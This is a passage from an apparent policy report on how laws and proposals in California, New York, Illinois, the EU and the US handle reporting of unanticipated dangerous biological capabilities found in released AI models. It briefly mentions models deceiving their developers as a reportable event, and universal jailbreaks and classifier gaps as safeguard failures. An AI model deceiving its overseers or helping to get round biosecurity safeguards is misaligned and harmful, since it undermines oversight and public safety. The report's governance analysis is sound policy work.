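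The virologist could contact the state herself through the Office of Emergency Services' online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to collect the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. She would struggle to explain why her finding qualifies. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. It can also pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies.

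The office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it contains no biological incidents, that will not mean nobody found a dangerous biological capability in 2026, because developers had no duty to report one.

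SB 53's reporting requirement is narrower than the law's stated purpose suggests. In the law's opening findings, legislators wrote that prompt reporting helps the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the aim as tracking "severe or high-risk events". Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, but that is unlikely to widen the requirement because the definition of "critical safety incident" so plainly requires harm. The law's yearly review of definitions may not widen it either, because the Department of Technology must consider whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident".

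SB 53 also requires the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The law doesn't expressly require the developer to correct that summary later, but it does ban false or misleading statements. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption probably covers the original safety report, but not later repetition of a claim in it that has since been disproved.

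Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks. Ignoring the virologist would therefore break the law only if the company's framework had promised to reassess a model after new evidence. They also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The virologist's finding might appear there if employees used the same model, but these summaries do not cover the danger from customers' use.

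California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. This penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents. The state encourages but does not require reports about general-purpose models below the law's computing threshold. Most biological design tools are excluded even from this voluntary reporting, because SB 53 requires a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output".

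### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature came closer to requiring reports before harm occurs when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version it passed, recorded in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), would have required developers to report any "safety incident", meaning either critical harm or an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

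Evidence of increased risk counted only if it came from one of four kinds of event: a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested; the theft, escape or misuse of its weights; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; or unauthorised use.

The virologist's finding does not clearly fit anything on this list. She had permission to use the model, it did what she asked, its weights were secure, and the classifiers worked as designed. Her best argument would have been that the pre-release assessment was an administrative control that had failed. A regulator might have accepted that, but the company could have replied that a mistaken judgement does not count as a failed control.

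The 2025 bill was better suited to failed safeguards and misuse. A universal jailbreak that got detailed weapons advice from a model could have counted as a critical failure of a technical control. The chikungunya project that Anthropic discovered involved unauthorised use, because the scientists used Claude through a platform that hid their location. Anthropic would still have had to decide whether the project showed an increased risk of mass casualties.

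Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after compromising with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, on a version that uses much of California's wording but keeps some of New York's provisions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's. The legislature made the agreed changes through a separate bill. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

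The amended text in the New York Legislature's *A. 9449* defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost exactly as SB 53 does. Developers must now report evidence of increased risk only when a model deceives them. The company would therefore not have to report the virologist's discovery, even if she made it after the law took effect.

New York kept a shorter deadline than California's. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. If health officials showed a company strong evidence at noon on a Monday that its model had helped someone cause a deadly outbreak, its report would be due by noon on Thursday, even if its own investigation had barely started. In California, the company would have at least 15 days, and it might argue that it had not yet "discovered" the incident.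 Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can share them with other government bodies, including the Attorney General, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law, which could include a broader reporting duty.

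The amendments lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. They also removed a requirement to keep records of safety tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate the tests. In the virologist's case, an outside specialist could have used such records to find out why the company's original test had missed the model's skill.

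### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a Carahsoft timeline. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that the state House passed it unanimously.

The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California and New York, so the virologist's finding would again go unreported. When an incident qualifies, the developer must report it to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

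Illinois also requires yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, its published risk assessments and the accuracy of its statements about risk. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

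An audit could reveal that a developer ignored a capability finding. Suppose the developer had promised in its framework to re-test a model whenever credible evidence contradicted its safety report, but a manager filed the virologist's email and did nothing. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, could describe this as a departure from the framework. The public might then learn of the problem, perhaps a year late. But the auditor would be checking whether the company had kept its promises, not testing the model's knowledge of virology. If the framework contained no such promise, the auditor might have no reason to mention the email.

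### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". As Standard Intelligence sets out, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

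The EU requirement covers far less severe events than the American laws do. If the student who followed a model's confident but wrong advice became seriously ill from the resulting infection, the developer might have to report it in the EU, but the case would fall far short of the 50 casualties in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The virologist's finding would still not qualify, because it has harmed nobody.

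The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains more detailed rules. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission (2025) published it in July 2025. The deadline for an initial report runs from the time the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
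- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A developer must report an incident even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was a cause. The developer reports to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, and to national authorities where relevant. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In the earlier example of the pathogen that made three people ill, a signatory would have 15 days to report serious illness, or 10 if one of the patients died.

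The Code's separate rules on "Model Reports" are more likely to cover a capability finding. A Model Report resembles a system card, but the developer gives it to the AI Office, normally without redactions. In it, the developer explains in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the explanation has been "materially undermined".

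One of the Code's examples of such grounds is any development suggesting that the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate". The virologist's finding fits this description well, because the developer based its decision partly on the belief that the model's troubleshooting advice was unreliable, and its own biologists have now confirmed that the advice is usually right. The case for an update would be even stronger if the developer had listed reliable expert-level troubleshooting among the conditions that would change its decision.

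The update rule applies when the developer's reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, even if nobody has misused the model or bypassed a safeguard. This is close to this report's working definition of an unanticipated dangerous capability, which also depends on comparing new evidence with the developer's earlier assessment. The serious-incident rule, by contrast, applies when a model has contributed to harm.

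The word "materially" leaves room for disagreement. If the developer had already assumed that the model might have this skill, and had relied on classifiers to block its misuse, the finding would change little. In the invented case, the classifiers did not block such questions, but the developer might still argue that the overall risk remains acceptable because troubleshooting is only one of many steps towards a weapon.

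However, the developer could not properly reach that conclusion without reassessing the model. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the conditions that require an update also require a full reassessment of the model's risks. If the developer no longer finds those risks acceptable, it must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

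The main weakness is the timing. The developer should complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" and then has five business days after approving it to give the AI Office access. If it took two weeks to repeat the virologist's test, a month to reassess the model and another week to approve the new report, the AI Office could learn of the finding about two months after her email. It would be hard to prove that the developer had missed a deadline. With the AI Office's agreement, a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report without delay.

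The Code also requires regular updates, at least every six months, for a developer's most capable models. The developer can skip one if the model's capabilities have not changed since the last report. The duty to update an undermined report applies whether or not a regular update is due, so it would still apply if a company argued after a surprise discovery that only people's knowledge of the model had changed.

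Signatories must also look for this kind of evidence after release. They must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. They can delay longer if publication would materially increase the risk, and companies could often claim this about biological findings. The virologist would not automatically have these protections because the developer did not select her as an evaluator.

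Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the Code, in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can show this in another way. It would have to report serious incidents, but the duty to update a Model Report might not apply to it in the same form. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models.

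The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025 and that the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model, order a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

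### The US federal government

The federal government used to have a reporting rule based on capabilities. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government ongoing information, including their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until official testing guidance was ready, those results had to cover any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons.

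The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Illinois later copied this threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order's threshold was only 10²³ operations, so it could cover some design tools that the state laws leave out.

This duty did not depend on whether the model had caused harm. The virologist's email would not have counted as a company's red-team result, but the biologists' repeat of her test probably would have. It is less certain how quickly the government would have learned of that result. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

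An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order expressly did not require a licence. Early access might have helped government testers find the model's skill before the virologist did, but it would not oblige the developer to tell them about the email she sent three months after the release.

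Participating companies may have agreed to report later discoveries too. Outsiders cannot check, because the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, The Information reported. The government can act on a released model without a reporting rule, but only if officials know that something is wrong. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

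A future federal rule could replace the state ones. All three states can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent, although a voluntary framework with unpublished terms seems unlikely to qualify. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's separate standard is in tension with the administration's efforts to replace state laws with a single federal one. Congress could pass a law that requires reports of dangerous capabilities nationwide, or one that ends the state duties without replacing them.

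### Should reporting wait for harm?

Lawmakers have good reasons to require reports only after harm. A death or injury has a date, a place and usually medical records, so a company can train its staff to recognise an incident and a court can decide whether they missed one. It is harder to agree on what a model can do. Even the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed widely about how much it had helped them. A company that could be fined for misjudging such evidence might report everything to be safe.

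A regulator could not cope if companies had to report every worrying test result. If they reported just 1% of the 100,000 false alarms in the earlier classifier example, officials would receive 1,000 reports about harmless research and might overlook a report of real danger. The reports might also describe dangerous biology, so the government would accumulate sensitive material that someone could steal. And companies might run fewer tests under such a rule.

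Work on incident reporting also tends to start from events that have already happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and covers only safety and rights incidents that AI has caused. Starting from past events works well in many industries because investigators can learn from one accident how to prevent the next.

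The first accident with a pathogen that spreads from person to person could already be a catastrophe. Reporting a dangerous capability is most useful before then, while the developer can still add a classifier or restrict access. A report filed after a critical safety incident mainly helps people respond to an outbreak and investigate its cause.

A developer may also never report an incident, because it cannot report one that nobody has connected to its model. Health officials could take weeks to recognise that an outbreak was deliberate, and longer to discover that the attacker had used an AI model. The EU Code's introductory text says that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of a serious incident. If the attacker used a service with zero data retention, there would be no stored record of the conversations.

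Existing laws also weaken the argument about clarity. California, New York and Illinois already require developers to report deception that has harmed nobody if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Judging whether a model's deception shows this is no easier than judging whether its skill in virology does. Legislators accepted some vagueness in the rules for deception and could do the same for biological capabilities.

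They could also keep the number of reports low by requiring one only when the developer has confirmed a dangerous ability that contradicts its published assessment. The virologist's finding would qualify, but almost none of the 1,000 reports in the example above would. Officials would also have a fixed document to compare the evidence with.

This rule would give companies a reason to write vaguer safety reports, since nothing can contradict a sufficiently hedged claim. The EU partly addresses this by requiring developers to state in advance what would undermine their reasoning. Regulators would have to read those statements at the time of release and reject the empty ones. That extra work seems worth doing to hear about a dangerous capability before someone uses it.

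### The laws compared

The table applies each rule to the virologist's finding, as the law stood in December 2026. If a rule doesn't require developers to report the finding, the table gives the deadline for events they must report under that rule.

| Rule | Must the developer report the finding? | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | No, because nobody has come to harm | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
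| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No, because nobody has come to harm | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | No, because nobody has come to harm | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
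| EU serious-incident rule, in force | No, because nobody has come to harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code's rule on updating Model Reports, for signatories | Probably yes, through an updated report | AI Office | A reasonable time to update, then five business days after approval | The same fines, if the failure also breaches the AI Act |
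| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | No longer; the company's repeat test would probably have counted | Federal government | Ongoing; a proposed rule would have made it quarterly | None now |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No known duty | Federal government | None made public | None known; the framework is voluntary |

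## Existing and proposed channels for reports

Officials in California, New York or Illinois would learn of the virologist's finding only if someone chose to tell them, and the EU's AI Office might not hear of it for two months. Voluntary channels could be faster. Developers share some safety information with one another and with government testers, and they sometimes contact the police. But they set up these channels for other purposes, and several researchers have proposed new ones that would be better suited to an unexpected discovery.

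### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the forum has been responsible since its launch in July 2023 for creating secure ways to share safety information. Its members signed a voluntary agreement to share such information in March 2025.

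The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm and include abilities related to biological weapons.

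The virologist's finding could count as a capability of concern. If the developer passed it on, its competitors could check whether their own models had the same skill. They could use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as designing tests, improving safeguards and planning for incidents, and not to build a better virology assistant.

Forum members do not have to share any particular finding, and an outside scientist would have to persuade a member to submit her finding. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments and plans a trial with AI companies that are not members. For now, a warning sent this way would not reach SpaceXAI, Mistral AI or Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

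The Frontier Model Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for handling dual-use biological prompts. Its progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, which mostly concern safeguards. It is unclear whether any company has warned its competitors about an unexpected biological capability.

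### Government testers and the police

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main testing body for AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, and it lists biosecurity among the risks CAISI evaluates.

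The agreements let CAISI assess models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with fewer safeguards or none. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

If the developer forwarded the virologist's email, CAISI would be well placed to repeat her test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. But the announcement mentions no duty to forward it. The agreements support information-sharing only in general terms, and CAISI is meant to be the main government contact for industry, not for the public.

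The centre's position is also unsettled. In May it had no permanent basis in law, and one director had lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company might hesitate to send a technical agency evidence of danger if it suspected the evidence would be used in a political dispute. Anthropic has particular reason for caution because the government forced it to withdraw two models in June.

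The voluntary testing framework that followed the June executive order may not help with biological capabilities. The order set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

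The UK's AI Security Institute has also made agreements with developers. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* mentions one with Microsoft that covers testing and evaluation. The institute's laboratory work on biology should help it judge the virologist's evidence. But as in the US, the announced purpose of the agreements is to test models, and a company would have to decide whether to pass on someone else's discovery.

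Police need a suspect or a threat to act on. OpenAI did not contact the police about the ChatGPT weapons queries, but Anthropic told government authorities about the chikungunya project. In the US, each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, so companies know whom to call about a dangerous user. The coordinator could do little with the virologist's report, because it describes what a model can do and nobody has committed a crime.

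### Precedents from other fields

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, and the two agree on a publication date that leaves time for a repair. If the company doesn't reply, or many companies' products share the flaw, a neutral coordinator can step in. Carnegie Mellon University has run one, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988.

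Agreeing on a publication date works less well for a biological skill, because the skill may remain in the model after the developer has blocked it. The coordinator's role is more useful here, because models trained on similar data tend to acquire similar skills and someone has to tell the other developers.

Aviation has both confidential and compulsory reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA is a good recipient because it can't punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within 10 days, but not for accidents or crimes.

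Anonymous reporting works in aviation partly because there are so many pilots. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a detailed description of an unusual finding could easily identify the company.

Companies in high-risk industries often have to report problems before anyone has been harmed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a US nuclear plant where a secondary containment system did not work for eight hours in 2024. The operator had to report this even though there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must similarly notify the US National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody becomes ill. Another federal programme can make unannounced inspections of laboratories that handle certain dangerous organisms.

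The closest precedent for reporting such capabilities is a US policy of May 2024 that requires scientists with federal funding to keep reassessing their work on dangerous pathogens. If an experiment unexpectedly produces something the policy covers, they must refer it for review by their institution and the funding agency, even if they did nothing wrong and nothing escaped. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a released model may likewise have done nothing wrong.

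This policy took effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. An AI rule modeled on the laboratory duty would therefore be based on a policy that the government has decided to replace.

### Sending different information to different recipients

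*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the 2024 paper by Kolt and colleagues with the list of biological abilities, also proposes a system for reporting them. Developers would report to government bodies, other developers, and independent specialists from universities and civil society. The specialists would also advise the government on what to ask for.

The central idea, differential disclosure, means giving each group only the information it needs. In the invented case, the developer would send the government a full account under its own name. Other developers and the specialists would learn what the model can do, how the company found out and which safeguards failed to cover it, but not the model's design or details of its training data. Within government, the company could limit the most dangerous details to a few agencies.

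The developer could also withhold its name from competitors to protect its reputation. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to identify a company from the tests it describes. That seems likely here, because the finding contradicts a specific claim in a published safety report.

Under the principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information receive it. This discourages companies from relying on others' work while hiding their own problems. To make their commitment credible, companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. But in biology, a small group that publishes a free design tool may never join, even though it may be the developer that most needs to hear about a danger its tool shares with others.

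Deciding who should receive a finding can also be hard. In the paper's biosecurity appendix, general evaluations of skills such as experimental design and practical laboratory knowledge go only to government, while evidence of dangerous dual-use abilities goes to all three groups. Skill in troubleshooting virology experiments could fit either category. If the developer classified it as a general skill, its competitors would not hear about it.

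Kolt and colleagues' system could start voluntarily or become law. They leave open how soon after a discovery a company should report.

### A clearing house in government

Another design, dating from June 2024, borrows more directly from software. It places a coordinator between "finders", who discover a dangerous capability, and "defenders", who can do something about it. A report would go through three steps:

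1. The finder tells the developer and a coordinating office in the US government. Developers would have a legal duty to report, while outside researchers and whistleblowers could report voluntarily.
2. The office checks what kind of danger the report describes and sends it to a working group of agencies for that danger. The health department would probably lead the group on biology, with help from defence, homeland security and other departments.
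3. The group verifies the finding and organises a response with the developer and others, such as companies that make synthetic DNA. A threat to hundreds of people or more would go to the president and the National Security Council.

The virologist could use this system without the developer's cooperation. She would have one office to write to, and its staff would know which government biologists should read her evidence.

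The plan gives a hypothetical example in which academic researchers test a new version of a biological design tool before its release. They find that the tool, when adapted and connected to other software, could help design more dangerous viruses. Some of its designs might also get past DNA companies' screening because they don't closely resemble known threats. The researchers tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator. If the developer fails to do so, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves.

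The biology group then has a defence laboratory check the finding, and other agencies assess what the tool could produce. In the longer term, the agencies ask the developer to verify users' identities and work with DNA companies on better screening. They also consider attaching a tamper-proof record to each design, so that a DNA company could see what the user asked the tool to make. Meanwhile, government scientists explore whether the tool can speed up work on vaccines.

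That example is easier than the virologist's case because the researchers make their discovery before release. The approach aims to give defenders time, which they have only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get access to it. The virologist's model has already been released, so anyone can use it. Keeping her discovery quiet would give the developer some time to restrict access. If the model were open-weight, secrecy would be the only protection, and it would last only until someone else made the same discovery.

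The coordinating office would have 15 staff and an estimated budget of about $8 million a year, and would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually. At 1,000 reports, each person would handle about 67 a year, or more than one a week. That would be manageable if most reports came from a few companies and known experts. But the hypothetical company that reported 1% of its classifier's false alarms would use up the office's entire capacity.

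### A duty to report when a safety claim weakens

Ortega proposes a stricter system with three phases. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Each claim in it must rest on evidence, such as a test result. After release, any event that weakens one of the claims counts as an incident.

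The virologist's finding would clearly count once the developer's own biologists had confirmed it, even though nobody has come to harm.

In the next phase, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, describing what happened, the effects and its response. If the danger were immediate, the agency would coordinate efforts to contain it. In the hypothetical case, the agency might only ask the developer to extend its classifiers to cover the new capability.

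Once any danger had passed, the agency could investigate the cause. It could demand the developer's documents and access to the model, including some of its internal workings. It could then order changes at that company and at others with the same weakness. For example, it might find that the original test used short questions while the virologist supplied full laboratory notes, and require every developer to test with realistic notes.

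Ortega bases these powers on those of other safety regulators. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, for example, the US regulator stationed inspectors permanently at every plant. The history also suggests that new rules can take a long time. The regulator began researching fire safety after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and issued the resulting rules in 1980, a gap longer than the time language models have been able to help with virology.

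Ortega doesn't say how strong evidence must be before it "weakens" a claim, so the 24 hours might begin with the virologist's email or with the company's confirmation. Ortega also doesn't settle how the rules would apply to open-weight models. To stop developers from making as few claims as possible, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable biological risk. A broad claim is harder to evade but also harder to disprove, and a company could argue that it still holds despite one new skill.

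### A classified channel in both directions

Companies may not know which of their models' abilities matter most to an attacker, because governments keep much of what they know about weapons programmes secret. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to address this problem. Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, previously directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction.

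Companies would send the centre evidence of suspicious users, dangerous prompts and answers, and new findings about their models' capabilities. They would not send proprietary information or logs that identify users. Analysts with security clearances would compare this material with intelligence about people and states seeking weapons, and would run classified tests on models. The centre would then return warnings and assessments to the companies, removing secret details where necessary.

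An analyst who read the developer's report of the virologist's finding might know that a hostile laboratory had been struggling with the kind of problem the model can now solve. Nobody at the company could have known this, and it would make a modest-looking skill a much more urgent concern. The analyst might instead know that such groups had already solved the problem without AI. This kind of knowledge is the strongest argument for the proposal, though the public would have no way to check how often analysts had it.

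Hersman would start with biology, where she sees broad agreement that serious AI risks are approaching and no established channel for government and industry to share information. CAISI's agreements already allow some classified testing, so the gap may be narrower than she suggests. But a centre with permanent staff, secure computers and clear legal authority could do much more than occasional tests.

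To win companies' trust, Hersman would bar the government from using shared threat data to punish them. The centre would stay separate from law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection, and companies would help govern it. She recommends early practice exercises to find where the arrangements fail.

### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What prompts a report | Legal force | Access to classified knowledge | Role of outside finders |
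|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Evidence of a dangerous ability, among other safety information | Voluntary at first, or part of a law | Government recipients may have it, but there is no set way to share it with companies | Specialists receive reports and give advice |
| Clearing house | Evidence of a dangerous dual-use capability | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for others | Agencies can use it when they assess a report | They can report directly to the coordinator |
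| Ortega | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Compulsory, and the agency can order changes | Not a central feature | They depend on the developer, though Ortega suggests adding a route for users |
| Hersman | Continuous sharing, including capability findings | Mainly voluntary, with legal protections | Yes, in both directions | No direct route |

Ortega's trigger is the clearest because it is based on claims the developer has already made. But the virologist could not start the process if the company ignored her email. The clearing house solves that problem, and it could use Ortega's trigger to determine when the developer must report. Its biology group could work with Hersman's centre when a finding needed to be compared with intelligence. Kolt and colleagues add the most useful rules for informing other developers.

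Combining the proposals in one body would create conflicts, however, because Hersman's centre depends on a promise that the government won't use shared information against companies, while Ortega's agency must be able to investigate companies and order changes. Two separate bodies could perform these roles, much as NASA and the FAA do in aviation. A company should not be able to avoid the regulator by reporting to the confidential centre first.

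The Frontier Model Forum prefers to keep early warnings voluntary. It argues that broad legal duties would produce too many reports, making the important ones harder to spot, and that companies would share less with one another if sharing could trigger a duty to report. The second point is a problem for Ortega's proposal. A developer that heard about the virologist's finding from a competitor might have to treat the news as an incident affecting its own model, and so might prefer not to hear it. The duty could instead begin when a developer confirms the ability in its own model, as long as the developer also had to check credible warnings promptly.

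If the reporting duty covered only confirmed findings that contradict a company's safety claims, the number of reports would also stay low. A voluntary system would cover only the companies that chose to join, and the least careful ones are unlikely to.

### Whether a duty to report would discourage testing

A company that must report bad results has a reason not to look for them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and a simple calculation shows when it is likely to matter. Suppose a test costs *c*, and there is a probability *p* that the model has a dangerous ability that the test would find. Reporting the ability would cost the company *r* in legal work, delays and lost reputation. If the company doesn't test, there is a probability *q* that someone else later exposes the ability, at a cost to the company of *h*. On financial grounds alone, it will test only if:

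c + p × r < p × q × h

In a hypothetical example, a company can pay $1 million for a test that has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous capability. Reporting that capability would cost $20 million. If the company does not test and the capability exists, there is a 10% chance that someone else will expose it, which would cost the company $100 million. The expected cost is $3 million with testing and $1 million without it, so the company would save money on average by not testing.

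Now suppose legal protection reduces the cost of reporting to $5 million, and a good channel for outsiders raises the chance of exposure to 30%. The expected cost of testing falls to $1.5 million, and the expected cost of not testing rises to $3 million, so the company would do better to test. A reporting duty should therefore come with protection for those who report and an easy way for outsiders to report, because without them it could discourage companies from testing.

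A law can also require the tests themselves, as the EU Code does for its signatories. That helps with known dangers, but a regulator cannot specify a test for an ability nobody has thought of, so companies still need their own reasons to look for unexpected abilities.

### Liability for what a report reveals

Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, to ease companies' fear of lawsuits. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from liability when they shared information about cyber threats in the way the law specified.

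Such protection can go too far. If a developer confirmed the virologist's finding, reported it and then did nothing for a year, the report should not protect the developer from a claim by someone harmed later. A better rule would prevent the report itself from being used as proof of fault, but leave the developer responsible for what it did next. Courts could still consider facts from other sources, such as the virologist's email. The developer would also lose its protection if it reported late or left out important evidence, much as a pilot loses protection by waiting too long to report.

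Some developers also worry that journalists or competitors could obtain reports through freedom-of-information requests. US law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from such requests. The coordinating office can reduce the risk further by telling companies to leave out details it doesn't need, such as how they trained the model.

### Competition and export-control law

Competition law restricts cooperation between rivals. If six leading developers discussed a dangerous capability and all agreed to delay the same kind of product, a regulator might suspect them of limiting competition. The Frontier Model Forum says its agreement has legal and technical arrangements to prevent violations. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a helpful precedent in a 2014 statement, when they assured companies that sharing information about cyber threats would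 not usually raise competition concerns.

A capability finding may be more commercially sensitive than a cyber threat, because a model that is unexpectedly good at virology is also a better product for drug companies. A similar statement about dangerous AI capabilities would therefore be useful. Hersman proposes that companies send anonymised data to a central body instead of to one another, which would reduce the legal risk further. Each company could then choose its own response, which is usually legally safer than deciding jointly.

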